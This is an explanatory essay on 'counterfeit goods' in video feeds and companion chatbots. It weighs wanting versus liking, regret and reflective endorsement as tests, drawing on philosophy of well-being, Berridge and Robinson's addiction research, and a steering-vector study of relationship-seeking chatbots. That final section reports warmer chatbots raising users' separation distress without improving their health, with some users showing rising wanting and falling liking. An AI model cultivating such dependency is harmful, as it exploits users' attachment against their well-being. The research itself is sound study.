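# Wanting, liking, regret and reflective endorsement as tests for counterfeit goods

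## Counterfeit goods and the tests proposed for them

A good is anything that makes a life go better for the person living it. A counterfeit, or hollow, good looks like a good such as friendship, knowledge or play but lacks what makes that good worth having. The idea matters because video feeds, games and companion chatbots take up hours of people's time and may supply only the appearance of company, learning or fun. Three tests might separate counterfeit goods from real ones: whether people like what they want, whether they regret it afterwards, and whether they endorse it on reflection.

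### Heavy use as proof of benefit

Companies that run these products judge them largely by engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) count only actions on a single item as engagement and classify return visits as retention. The wider sense used here covers both, because a company can read either as a sign that people are getting something out of the product.

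Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, testified in Los Angeles on 18 February 2026 in a lawsuit against Meta and Google. The plaintiff, a young woman whom press reports call Kaley, was suing over harm she attributed to Instagram and YouTube. According to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg told the jury of a basic assumption: "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Even if that is true, people may also use a product more for other reasons, so time spent on Instagram is a sign of value only to the extent that those reasons can be ruled out. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, named addiction as one such reason. Zuckerberg allowed that this "can be true" but did not think it applied to Instagram. The jury found against Meta, which appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's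 *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

Zuckerberg also described time spent as a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing that matters, and it is easy to lose track of what the proxy stands for. *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta's under-13 users and usage goals* (CBS News) reports his testimony that Meta uses time spent as a proxy for how it performs against competitors such as TikTok, which is different from value to users. A proxy can also become a target. *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lanier showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by 12% the following year. Zuckerberg replied that the company no longer has such goals.

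Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices. The simplest rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, is that option X is at least as good as option Y for a person who chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. By this rule, someone who watches a ninth video when they could have gone to bed ranks the video at least as high as sleep. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked, with or without much thought.

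Ranking algorithms apply the first idea on a large scale. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Most researchers who evaluate recommender systems also use measures that treat behaviour as the ground truth for user satisfaction, a practice that *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) criticizes.

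In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill. The host can't tell these cases apart by watching the guest eat, so even a host who means well and earns nothing from chips can make matters worse. Zuckerberg had noticed something similar by 2018. In a remark that Cunningham and colleagues quote, he said that posts tend to draw more engagement as they approach the limit of what the rules allow, even from people who later say they disliked them.

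Some economists would object to the story about the guest because they think preferences are just patterns of choice. Their opponents, the mentalists, think preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a person's choices can differ from their preferences. Anyone who says that the guest ate more chips than they really wanted has more or less sided with the mentalists.

### What makes a good hollow

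Calling something a counterfeit good requires some idea of what the genuine goods are. Philosophers provide this most directly with an objective list, a list of things that are good for a person whatever their tastes. Christopher Heathwood offers a first attempt that includes happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom, rational activity, creative activity and being respected. Hooker's shorter list, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, consists of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Hooker tests each candidate by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the candidate good. The candidate goes on the list if the life with more of it is better for the person living it, and no other good that came along with it explains why.

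The adjectives in Hooker's list matter because some knowledge and achievements count for more than others. Knowing the basic truths of biology counts for more than knowing the batting averages of a team's middling players in one month thirty-three years ago. A long and difficult achievement counts for more than a narrow and easy one, at least before counting side benefits such as pleasure.

An instance is hollow when it resembles a listed good but lacks the feature that put that good on the list. Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends five years on the disappearance of a child and dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. She felt the same satisfaction that a real discovery would have given her, so nobody could have found the defect by asking her how she felt. On a smaller scale, a short video can leave viewers feeling that they have learned something when its claim was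 false or trivial.

Friendship has more outward signs to copy. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a companion chatbot remembers, uses empathetic and supportive language, and builds up a history with a particular user. In the interviews behind *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants felt that their AI companions saw and understood them, and one took her companion's habit of recalling small details from days before as a sign that it genuinely cared. The relationship may still be one-sided. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, points out that friendship can take effort and dedication and may involve sharing in a friend's suffering. Unless the chatbot has troubles of its own, the user has nothing to share in. Another interview participant said she turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her, but constant agreement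 is at best odd in a friend.

Play is the least secure of the three examples because philosophers dispute whether it belongs on the list. The legal philosopher John Finnis once counted it as a basic good in its own right, but according to *Vignettes of insight*, he now places play and beauty under knowledge and excellence in performance. How play is classified affects which games count as hollow. If play is worth having because people do it for its own sake, a game becomes hollow when the player logs in only to keep a daily streak alive. But if its value lies in skilled performance, a game that needs no skill is hollow even for a player who loves it.

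Something hollow can still have value. Hooker's list of goods includes pleasure, and Hooker argues that even a passive pleasure, such as savouring a drink each night before bed, adds a little to a life. Calling something counterfeit makes sense only in relation to a specific good. A run of funny videos, for example, can provide real pleasure but counterfeit knowledge.

### Four cases

Four cases help to keep the discussion concrete.

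- **A late-night session of short videos.** The viewer means to watch for ten minutes and stops after two hours. Some clips were funny, a few seemed informative, and the viewer could not name many of them the next morning.
- **A month with a companion chatbot.** The user talks every evening to a program of the kind that *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) defines by its ability to keep up long-term relationships with users. It asks about the user's day and remembers the answers.
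- **An evening with an old friend.** The person nearly cancelled, being tired. The conversation included an argument and some unwelcome advice.
- **An hour of hard practice on an instrument.** The player repeats one difficult passage, mostly gets it wrong, and enjoys little of it.

Most people would call the evening and the practice real goods, so a test that rejects them is flawed. The video session is the usual example of a suspected counterfeit. The chatbot case is hard because people who agree on every fact about the month may still disagree about what the user got from it.

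### The three tests and what would make them good

An activity is suspect under the liking test if a person feels strongly drawn to it but gets little pleasure from it while it lasts. This can happen because wanting and liking are partly separate processes in the brain. An activity is suspect under the regret test if the person later judges that they should have acted otherwise and feels bad about it. It is suspect under the endorsement test if the person would not approve of it, or of their desire for it, after informed and unhurried thought.

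None of the three tests measures time spent. At the trial, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that people can be clinically addicted to social media and spoke instead of "problematic use", which CBS News explains as spending more time on Instagram than one feels good about. Even that standard depends on users' judgement of their own behaviour, not just on minutes, and it falls somewhere between regret and endorsement. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) comes closer to the endorsement test with what it terms considered preferences, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

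A test for counterfeit goods can reject a real good, which is a false alarm, or pass a counterfeit, which is a miss. A test could avoid every miss by rejecting everything, or every false alarm by passing everything, so the difficulty is keeping both errors low at once. Small changes in a test's wording can matter. The liking test rejects the hour of practice if it simply requires pleasure. It need not do so if it compares how strongly people are drawn to an activity with how much they enjoy it, because few people feel strongly drawn to a passage they keep getting wrong.

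A test's usefulness also depends on how common counterfeits are. Suppose that 20 of a person's 100 hours online are hollow, and that a test catches 80% of the hollow hours but wrongly rejects 20% of the real ones. A product that removed every hour the test rejected would remove 16 hollow hours and 16 real ones, even though the test's error rates seem reasonable.

Finding the error rates requires a standard to check the test against. A doctor can compare a quick test for a disease with a slower, more reliable one. Well-being has no agreed equivalent, because philosophers disagree about what the test should detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into three families, which lead to different conclusions about the month with the chatbot.

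Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For them a good test detects missing pleasure, so the liking test comes close to measuring well-being itself, and a month of pleasant conversation is not a counterfeit of anything that matters. The usual objection is a thought experiment about a machine that could give a person any experiences they like for the rest of their life. Fletcher notes in *Objective list theories* that life outside the machine contains achievement and friendship that life inside lacks, so list theorists can readily explain why life outside is better.

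Desire theorists hold that a person does well when they get what they want, whether or not they know it. Whether a chatbot benefits a user in this way depends on what the user wanted. A user who wanted somebody to care about them, and wrongly believes that the chatbot does, has an unfulfilled desire, while one who wanted a pleasant talk has got what they wanted. The second kind of user may be common. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed data on 467 active users of conversational AI and found that people could reach deep companionship without attributing a mind to the system. Desire theories have trouble with strange desires. Hooker mentions someone who wants, for its own sake, to count the blades of grass along a street, and doubts that getting this would do the person any good.

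For objective list theorists, a test should detect whether the listed good is present, and the person's attitudes are at most evidence of that. A woman might resent a relationship for years and then realize that it was one of the most significant things in her life. On Hooker's view, the relationship was adding to her well-being all along, and would have been even if she had never realized it. If so, a regret or endorsement test would have wrongly classed the relationship as counterfeit during those years. Such a test could also fail to detect a counterfeit, since a person can be content with their life while deluded about whether they have good friends.

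Reichlin leaves more room for attitudes. For Reichlin, a real good is one that most people desire, enjoy once they have it, find lastingly satisfying, can come to appreciate if they had overlooked it, and miss badly when it goes. These marks don't license the three tests, though, because they apply to kinds of good and to people in general. They can show that friendship is a real good, but not whether a particular user's month with a chatbot was a case of friendship, which is what a test for counterfeits has to determine.

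The dispute also affects how well-being is measured. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) finds little consensus on how to define well-being and describes this as a major open problem for such systems. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022) argues that nobody can say whether a pattern of use is better or worse for a user without an explicit judgement about what well-being is for that user. In Sahandi and Banks's results, users with closer ties to their AI reported that their need for relatedness was better satisfied, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness. These associations don't establish causation, and they look like a benefit if the standard is felt relatedness but much less like one if it is loneliness.

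The tests can still be checked in some cases. If the viewer disliked most of the two hours of video, wanted to stop and learned nothing, the session was poor on any of the three theories, and a test that passes it has failed to detect a counterfeit. But a user might want the conversations with the chatbot, enjoy them and endorse them after careful thought. Whether the tests have then missed a counterfeit depends on which theory of well-being is right.

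## Wanting and liking as separate processes in the brain

The liking test works only if a person can feel strongly drawn to something without enjoying it to the same degree. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and that people and animals sought these things for that pleasure. If so, wanting something more would just mean liking it more. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), Berridge and Robinson, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, recall that they held this view themselves. They ran an experiment on rats to add more evidence for it, but the result went against it.

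### How researchers measure wanting and liking

A rat can't say whether it enjoyed its food, so researchers watch its face. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* describes the taste-reactivity test, in which a researcher runs a sugar solution directly into the animal's mouth and records how its face and body move. A rat that likes the taste licks its lips and moves its tongue in and out rhythmically. A bitter taste makes it gape. Human babies, monkeys and apes make similar faces. Because the animal doesn't have to walk, choose or work to get the sugar, researchers can test even a rat with no motivation at all.

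Wanting shows up earlier, in what the animal does to get the reward. Researchers record how hard it works, how much it eats and how it responds to a cue that signals food. Some rats respond by going to where the food will arrive, while others go to the cue itself, although it isn't food. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, see similar behavior in drug users who search for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. With human volunteers, researchers can also measure how hard someone squeezes a handgrip to earn a reward, or how strongly a picture of it captures their attention.

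Berridge and Robinson named this pull incentive salience. They often put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from the everyday sense. Neither kind of measurement detects a feeling directly. Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* that, in the theory, "wanting" and "liking" both refer to processes that come before conscious experience. A rat licking its lips is evidence of pleasure, and good evidence if the licking changes when the pleasure should change.

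### Experiments that pull them apart

In the 1989 experiment, researchers injected rats with a toxin that destroys the cell connections carrying dopamine from the midbrain to the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and in particular to a part of it called the nucleus accumbens. Some rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in these areas, and according to Robinson and Berridge they never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they still showed the normal signs of liking sugar solution when it ran into their mouths.

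With almost no dopamine left, the rats still reacted to a taste according to how good it was to them. After the researchers trained them to dislike the sweet taste, they gaped and shook their heads at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their liking reactions to a different sweet taste. These results count against the objection that lip-licking is a fixed reflex, no more informative about pleasure than a knee jerk.

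Removing dopamine shows only that liking can survive without it. Extra dopamine might still add pleasure, so Berridge and a colleague stimulated the same system with implanted electrodes. Berridge and Robinson report that this quadrupled the rats' wanting to eat, but their faces showed no more pleasure than before. Doctors had earlier implanted so-called pleasure electrodes in a few human patients. Berridge and Robinson suspect that many of these also switched on wanting and may not have felt very pleasant.

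Berridge's laboratory found several small brain areas, which it calls hedonic hotspots, where opioids or endocannabinoids (the brain's own versions of heroin-like and marijuana-like chemicals) make a rat react to sugar as if it tasted better. The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens takes up only 10% of that structure, about one cubic millimetre in a rat and probably about a cubic centimetre in a person. Stimulating the other 90% can produce intense wanting but no extra liking, and dopamine doesn't increase liking even inside the hotspots. Another hotspot, in the ventral pallidum at the base of the forebrain, is the only known place where a small injury eliminates normal pleasure and makes a rat respond to sugar with disgust. Berridge and Robinson suggest that the small size and fragility of this system may explain why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

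Wanting can't be assigned to dopamine alone, because opioids affect both wanting and liking, depending on where in the brain they act. *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* describes rat studies in which an opioid drug increased wanting for food across the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens but increased liking in only one corner of that shell. The result is firmer for dopamine, which in these experiments changed how much rats wanted a taste but not how much they liked it.

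Wanting and liking separate most sharply in experiments that Robinson and Berridge describe as "wanting what hurts". The researchers put a rod that gives mildly painful electric shocks in a rat's cage. Rats normally touch such a rod once or twice and then avoid it. Each time a rat encountered the rod, the researchers used light to activate cells in its amygdala, which feeds into the wanting circuits. These rats kept returning to touch the rod and would climb over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation doesn't increase liking, and the shocks stayed unpleasant. Rats that received the same stimulation with sugar pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine, and rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse.

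These experiments all involve toxins, electrodes or lasers, which limits what they reveal about ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* makes this objection, arguing that wanting normally works by changing how rewarding something is, and that the cases where wanting and liking separate often involve artificial interference with dopamine or an illness such as addiction. Robinson and Berridge can accept that the two usually go together. Animals learn to want what they have liked before, and a species that wanted things at random would be unlikely to survive. But the objection means that anyone who applies the liking test to an everyday activity needs some reason to think that wanting has separated from liking in that case.

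### How wanting can grow while liking stays the same

Repeated drug use is one such reason. People usually think of tolerance, in which a drug's effect weakens with use. Some effects grow stronger instead, and pharmacologists call this sensitization. Robinson and Berridge combined it with their findings on dopamine in 1993 to form the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction. The argument has three premises:

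1. In vulnerable individuals, repeated doses with gaps between them make the dopamine system release more dopamine in response to the drug and react more strongly to cues for it.
2. This change lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug.
3. Dopamine controls how much people want a reward, not how much they like it.

A vulnerable user will therefore want the drug more and more, whether or not they enjoy it more, and will remain at risk of relapse long after withdrawal ends.

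The extra wanting comes in bursts lasting seconds or minutes, mostly when the person encounters or vividly imagines something connected with the drug. The bursts also depend on surroundings. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they know they can't light up, and start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Stress and excitement can strengthen the bursts, and Robinson and Berridge note that even happy events such as winning the lottery reportedly bring on relapse in some people.

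A ten-year study of heavy drinkers, which Robinson and Berridge cite, fits the theory well. People who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over the years, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". They would all have passed a test that asked only about enjoyment, and even a test that compares wanting with liking would work better if it tracked both over time.

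Patients with Parkinson's disease provide evidence that dopamine causes such changes in people. The disease destroys dopamine cells, and many patients take medicines that act directly on dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of these patients may experience strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or internet use. The disease itself is an unlikely cause, because untreated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Other patients crave L-dopa, a medicine that the body converts into dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In brain scans of these patients, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they wanted drugs, but not with how much they liked them.

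Uncertainty can also strengthen wanting without any drug. Rats approach a cue that leads to food half the time more than one that leads to food every time, even though the uncertain cue yields half as much food on average. Experience with uncertain food rewards also makes rats react more strongly to amphetamine later and take more of it, which resembles a mild version of the drugs' own effect. Robinson and Berridge think this may help to explain gambling. A late-night viewer who swipes without knowing whether the next clip will be funny faces a similar schedule of rewards, although a rat's interest in a food cue is weak evidence about a person's interest in a phone.

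### Wanting, considered desire and predicted pleasure

In everyday speech, "I want to watch another video" can mean at least three different things. The speaker may feel a pull towards the screen, which is wanting in Berridge and Robinson's sense. They may have a considered desire, an aim they have in mind and could defend. Or they may expect to enjoy the next video.

The viewer in the late-night session might decide at half past eleven that she wants to be asleep by midnight, so her considered desire is to stop watching. Her predicted pleasure is low, because the last few clips were dull. But when a notification arrives, her wanting is high and she reaches for the phone anyway. She finds the next clip mildly funny, so her liking is modest.

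Recovering addicts show the conflict between wanting and considered desire most clearly. They can sincerely intend to stay off a drug and still relapse when a cue triggers the urge. Wanting can also differ from predicted pleasure, which is less familiar because people often pursue what they expect to enjoy. According to Robinson and Berridge, some addicts feel intense urges for drugs they no longer expect to like much.

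A person can want something without being aware of it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press two buttons, one that delivered salt water and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more, but said that both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, and often insisted that they had pressed the two equally. A questionnaire about desire would not have detected their preference for the cocaine button.

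Some philosophers and psychologists deny that addicts act under compulsion, because addicts can often resist and respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts can often resist, but compare addiction to prolonged hunger. A starving person can refuse food several times, yet few could refuse it every time. On their account, an extreme urge works through a person's choices rather than overriding them as a strong wind would, which is what Aristotle's idea of compulsion requires. If they are right, a person can choose to do something and still be compelled, and a revealed preference may reflect nothing more than strong wanting. Which desires matter for a person's well-being is a philosophical question that brain research can't settle.

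### What happens when researchers test people

Early human studies largely agreed with the work on rats, but later results have been more mixed. In the early studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced volunteers' desire for more cocaine or amphetamine without reducing how much pleasure they reported, and patients with Parkinson's disease gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, came closest to repeating the animal experiments on people. They gave 131 healthy volunteers amisulpride (which blocks dopamine receptors), naltrexone (which blocks opioid receptors) or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handgrip to improve their chances of getting chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. They rated how much they wanted each reward beforehand and how much they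 liked it afterwards, while sensors recorded activity in the muscles that control smiling and frowning.

Both drugs made people work less hard for the milk, by about 7% with amisulpride and 8% with naltrexone. Only naltrexone seemed to affect smiling during the reward. People on the placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more, and people on naltrexone smiled less at those rewards. This fits the rat findings, but the smiling result is shaky. It was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09), although a separate Bayesian analysis supported it. Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking, so the questionnaires alone would have shown no effect of the drugs.

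Soutschek and colleagues gave the same two drugs to other volunteers and found nearly the opposite pattern in the ratings. Participants lay in a brain scanner and rated how much they wanted or liked everyday objects such as candles and batteries. Naltrexone lowered the average wanting rating from 4.9 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale and left liking at 5.2. Amisulpride had no clear effect on either. The drop in wanting is compatible with the rat studies, in which opioids affect both processes, but a theory that ties wanting to dopamine doesn't explain why the dopamine blocker had no clear effect. One possible explanation is the dose, since Korb and colleagues describe the 400 milligrams they used as relatively low, and smaller doses of amisulpride can raise dopamine activity. Participants also weren't using the objects when they rated them, so the liking ratings measured a favourable attitude to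 an object rather than pleasure during consumption.

The scans from this experiment help show why self-reports are hard to interpret. Ratings of wanting and liking both rose with activity in the striatum, and the peaks lay only three millimetres apart when the researchers allowed each rating to account for whatever the two had in common. People who say they want something mostly say they like it too. That could be because wanting and liking usually go together, or because people answer both questions from the same general impression. A survey with one question about each can't show which explanation is right.

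*Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019) more directly challenges the idea that dopamine affects only wanting. Twenty-seven people listened to music in three sessions, once after taking levodopa (L-dopa), once after risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, and once after a placebo. Neither the listeners nor the experimenters knew which was which. Levodopa increased both the listeners' pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it, while risperidone reduced both.

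ICREA, a Catalan research institution, suggests in its account of the study that dopamine may have a different or additional role in abstract human pleasures such as music. Levodopa may instead have increased only wanting, and people who were eager to hear more may have described the music as more pleasurable. Or wanting and liking may be hard to separate in music, even in principle, because part of the enjoyment of a song is waiting for the chorus. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it had no measure like the rat's facial reactions to check the ratings against.

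A newer brain-imaging study makes a simple link between dopamine and musical pleasure less likely. In *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues (2026) played 15 people a pleasant version of music and a deliberately dissonant one. Listeners rated the pleasant version at about 84 out of 100 and the dissonant one at about 31. Activity at one type of dopamine receptor in the striatum differed between music and silence, but was the same for both versions. This suggests the receptors respond to something about music other than how pleasant it sounds. The sample was small and the study covered only that type of receptor, so dopamine could still affect musical pleasure through another.

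The evidence on opioids and music is also mixed. Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017), in *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, found that naltrexone weakened people's emotional responses to music, both positive and negative. Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025) note in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* that two later studies did not find an effect on felt pleasure. In their own scans of 15 women, those who felt more musical chills had less of a tracer chemical attached to opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens. Researchers usually take this to mean that the brain has released its own opioids, which compete with the tracer. But in several regions the women had more tracer attached during music than during silence, which would normally suggest the opposite.

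Money may be a poor reward for studying liking. *Opioidergic modulation of monetary incentive delay fMRI responses* reports that the opioid fentanyl changed neither wanting-related nor liking-related brain activity in a task that pays people small sums. The paper suggests that the task measures how much a cue stands out, and recommends food, sex or social contact as better rewards. If so, some of the mixed results come from tasks that produced little pleasure for a drug to change.

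The distinction between wanting and liking matters to the liking test mainly because it affects how each should be measured. Effort, attention and responses to cues measure wanting better than a questionnaire, because people can be wrong about what draws them. Liking is harder to measure, because people's facial expressions are a noisy signal of it and their pleasure ratings may partly reflect wanting. The separation is well established in rats tasting sugar and plausible in people taking drugs, but researchers haven't shown that it holds equally for complex pleasures such as music or conversation.

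### Replies to the critics

Some critics argued that Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction is wrong because addicts often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge reply that the theory requires only that wanting grow more than liking. They accept part of the blame for the confusion, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. The reply is convincing, and the ten-year study of drinkers supports it.

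Others think that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that cocaine causes fairly mild withdrawal and that people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Another rival theory treats addiction as an automatic habit. Robinson and Berridge object that addicts are too ingenious in finding money, locating a dealer and negotiating a purchase for their behavior to look automatic.

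Critics have questioned whether sensitization happens under realistic conditions, pointing out that rats with access to cocaine for six or more hours a day showed no sign of it. Robinson and Berridge answer that tolerance hides sensitization for the first days or weeks after heavy use stops, and that sensitization appears when researchers test the same kind of rats 30 days later. They add that short binges with breaks between them, which are closer to how people take cocaine, produce the strongest sensitization.

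Some researchers doubt that the theory covers opioid drugs, because two brain-imaging studies found no dopamine release after people addicted to heroin received an opioid. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the participants were on methadone and had taken their last dose only a day before the scan. Two studies of people who were not dependent on opioids found dopamine release. Robinson and Berridge concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

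Together, these replies could explain away almost any negative result, because tolerance may hide sensitization in the first weeks and an unfamiliar laboratory may suppress it later. But the theory can still be tested, since it predicts that sensitization should appear after a month without the drug, in surroundings that the person associates with taking it. The rat experiments have confirmed the part about timing.

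Robinson and Berridge developed the theory to explain drug addiction, but they now believe that some people can become sensitized to an activity without taking drugs. In brain scans, compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive pornography use show unusually strong responses to cues for their own compulsion, though the scans can't show whether these responses caused the compulsion or resulted from it. Most people who use drugs don't become addicted. Only 25–40% of those who try heroin do, and Robinson and Berridge think that many users never become sensitized and take drugs for ordinary reasons such as pleasure, relief or company. People who spend hours on a feed or a chatbot may also have ordinary reasons, so the time they spend doesn't by itself show that their wanting has grown beyond their liking.

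## Looking for wanting without liking in video feeds and companion chatbots

Two recent experiments, one on a chatbot and the other on TikTok, looked for a gap between wanting and liking. The chatbot researchers concluded that wanting and liking had begun to separate within a month. The TikTok researchers also found a gap, but they traced it to weak liking rather than strong wanting and argued that the pattern doesn't look like addiction. The two teams measured wanting so differently that both could be right.

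### A month of conversations with a chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 2,028 UK adults who were paid to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study tested how people respond when a chatbot is more or less relationship-seeking. As the paper uses the term, a relationship-seeking chatbot makes jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, gradually reveals things about itself and acts as if it were invested in the user.

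A written prompt can produce this behaviour, but users can talk a chatbot out of its prompt, so the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it processes text. They trained it on pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. Adding the vector makes the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the distant one more likely. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number between −1 and 1. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot at one of five doses for the whole month, and to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy.

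After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking (warm) versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding (cold) ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. People tiring of the warm versions explains only about half of this change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold versions at any stage, so the change had more to do with enjoyment than with usefulness.

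Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through what they call separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher among people with a relationship-seeking chatbot. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so they may have been reacting to the farewell rather than to a desire that had been growing all month.

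Kirk and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Those who had spent the month with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 5.8 points higher than those with a relationship-avoiding one, after adjustment for their initial answers. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the chatbot's warmth made no clear difference to this answer a month later, so repeated contact seems to matter. But people can intend to use a chatbot again without craving it, because they might have decided after a month that it was worthwhile.

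The experiment's only behavioural measure was a choice on the last day. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness than the others (66 against 36 on the 100-point scale). Moderately warm chatbots received the most goodbyes, but the relationship-seeking versions as a group received no clearly higher share than the relationship-avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The goodbye choice was the only measure of wanting that required participants to give up something, and it is weaker evidence than the questionnaires that warmth increases wanting.

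Talking to a warmer chatbot did not improve people's psychological health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect over four weeks. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a warmer chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month.

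These figures compare one chatbot with another, not with having no chatbot. The single-session study comes closest to providing that comparison. People who discussed personal matters every weekday ended the month in about the same emotional health as people who had discussed them once. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other. Still, neither comparison shows any sign that the month of personal conversations helped people.

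### What the four user profiles can show

Averages can hide opposite responses, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated trends for each participant. They fitted one line to the participant's ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, which they treated as liking, and another to the participant's separation distress, which they treated as wanting. They then sorted participants by whether each line went up or down.

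| | Liking rose | Liking fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% | 68.2% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% | 31.9% |
| **Total** | 59.0% | 41.1% | 100.1% |

(The total exceeds 100% because of rounding.)

The researchers describe the 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. But many participants would be in this group even if the two trends were unrelated. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the trends were independent, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would be expected to show both.

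The actual share is lower than that, so wanting and liking tended to move together. Wanting rose in 77% of the people whose liking rose, but in only 56% of those whose liking fell. We would expect this if people were mostly sorry to lose a chatbot because they had come to enjoy it. The sorting also uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose enjoyment fell by one point counts the same as one who came to find the conversations tedious.

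The randomized comparison is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person will show both rising wanting and falling liking. That difference of about 4 percentage points, together with the odds ratio of 1.28, implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The statistical evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test). The estimated effect was larger for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and personal conversations, compared with people who had neither, at one extra case for every 11 people, or roughly 27% against 18%.

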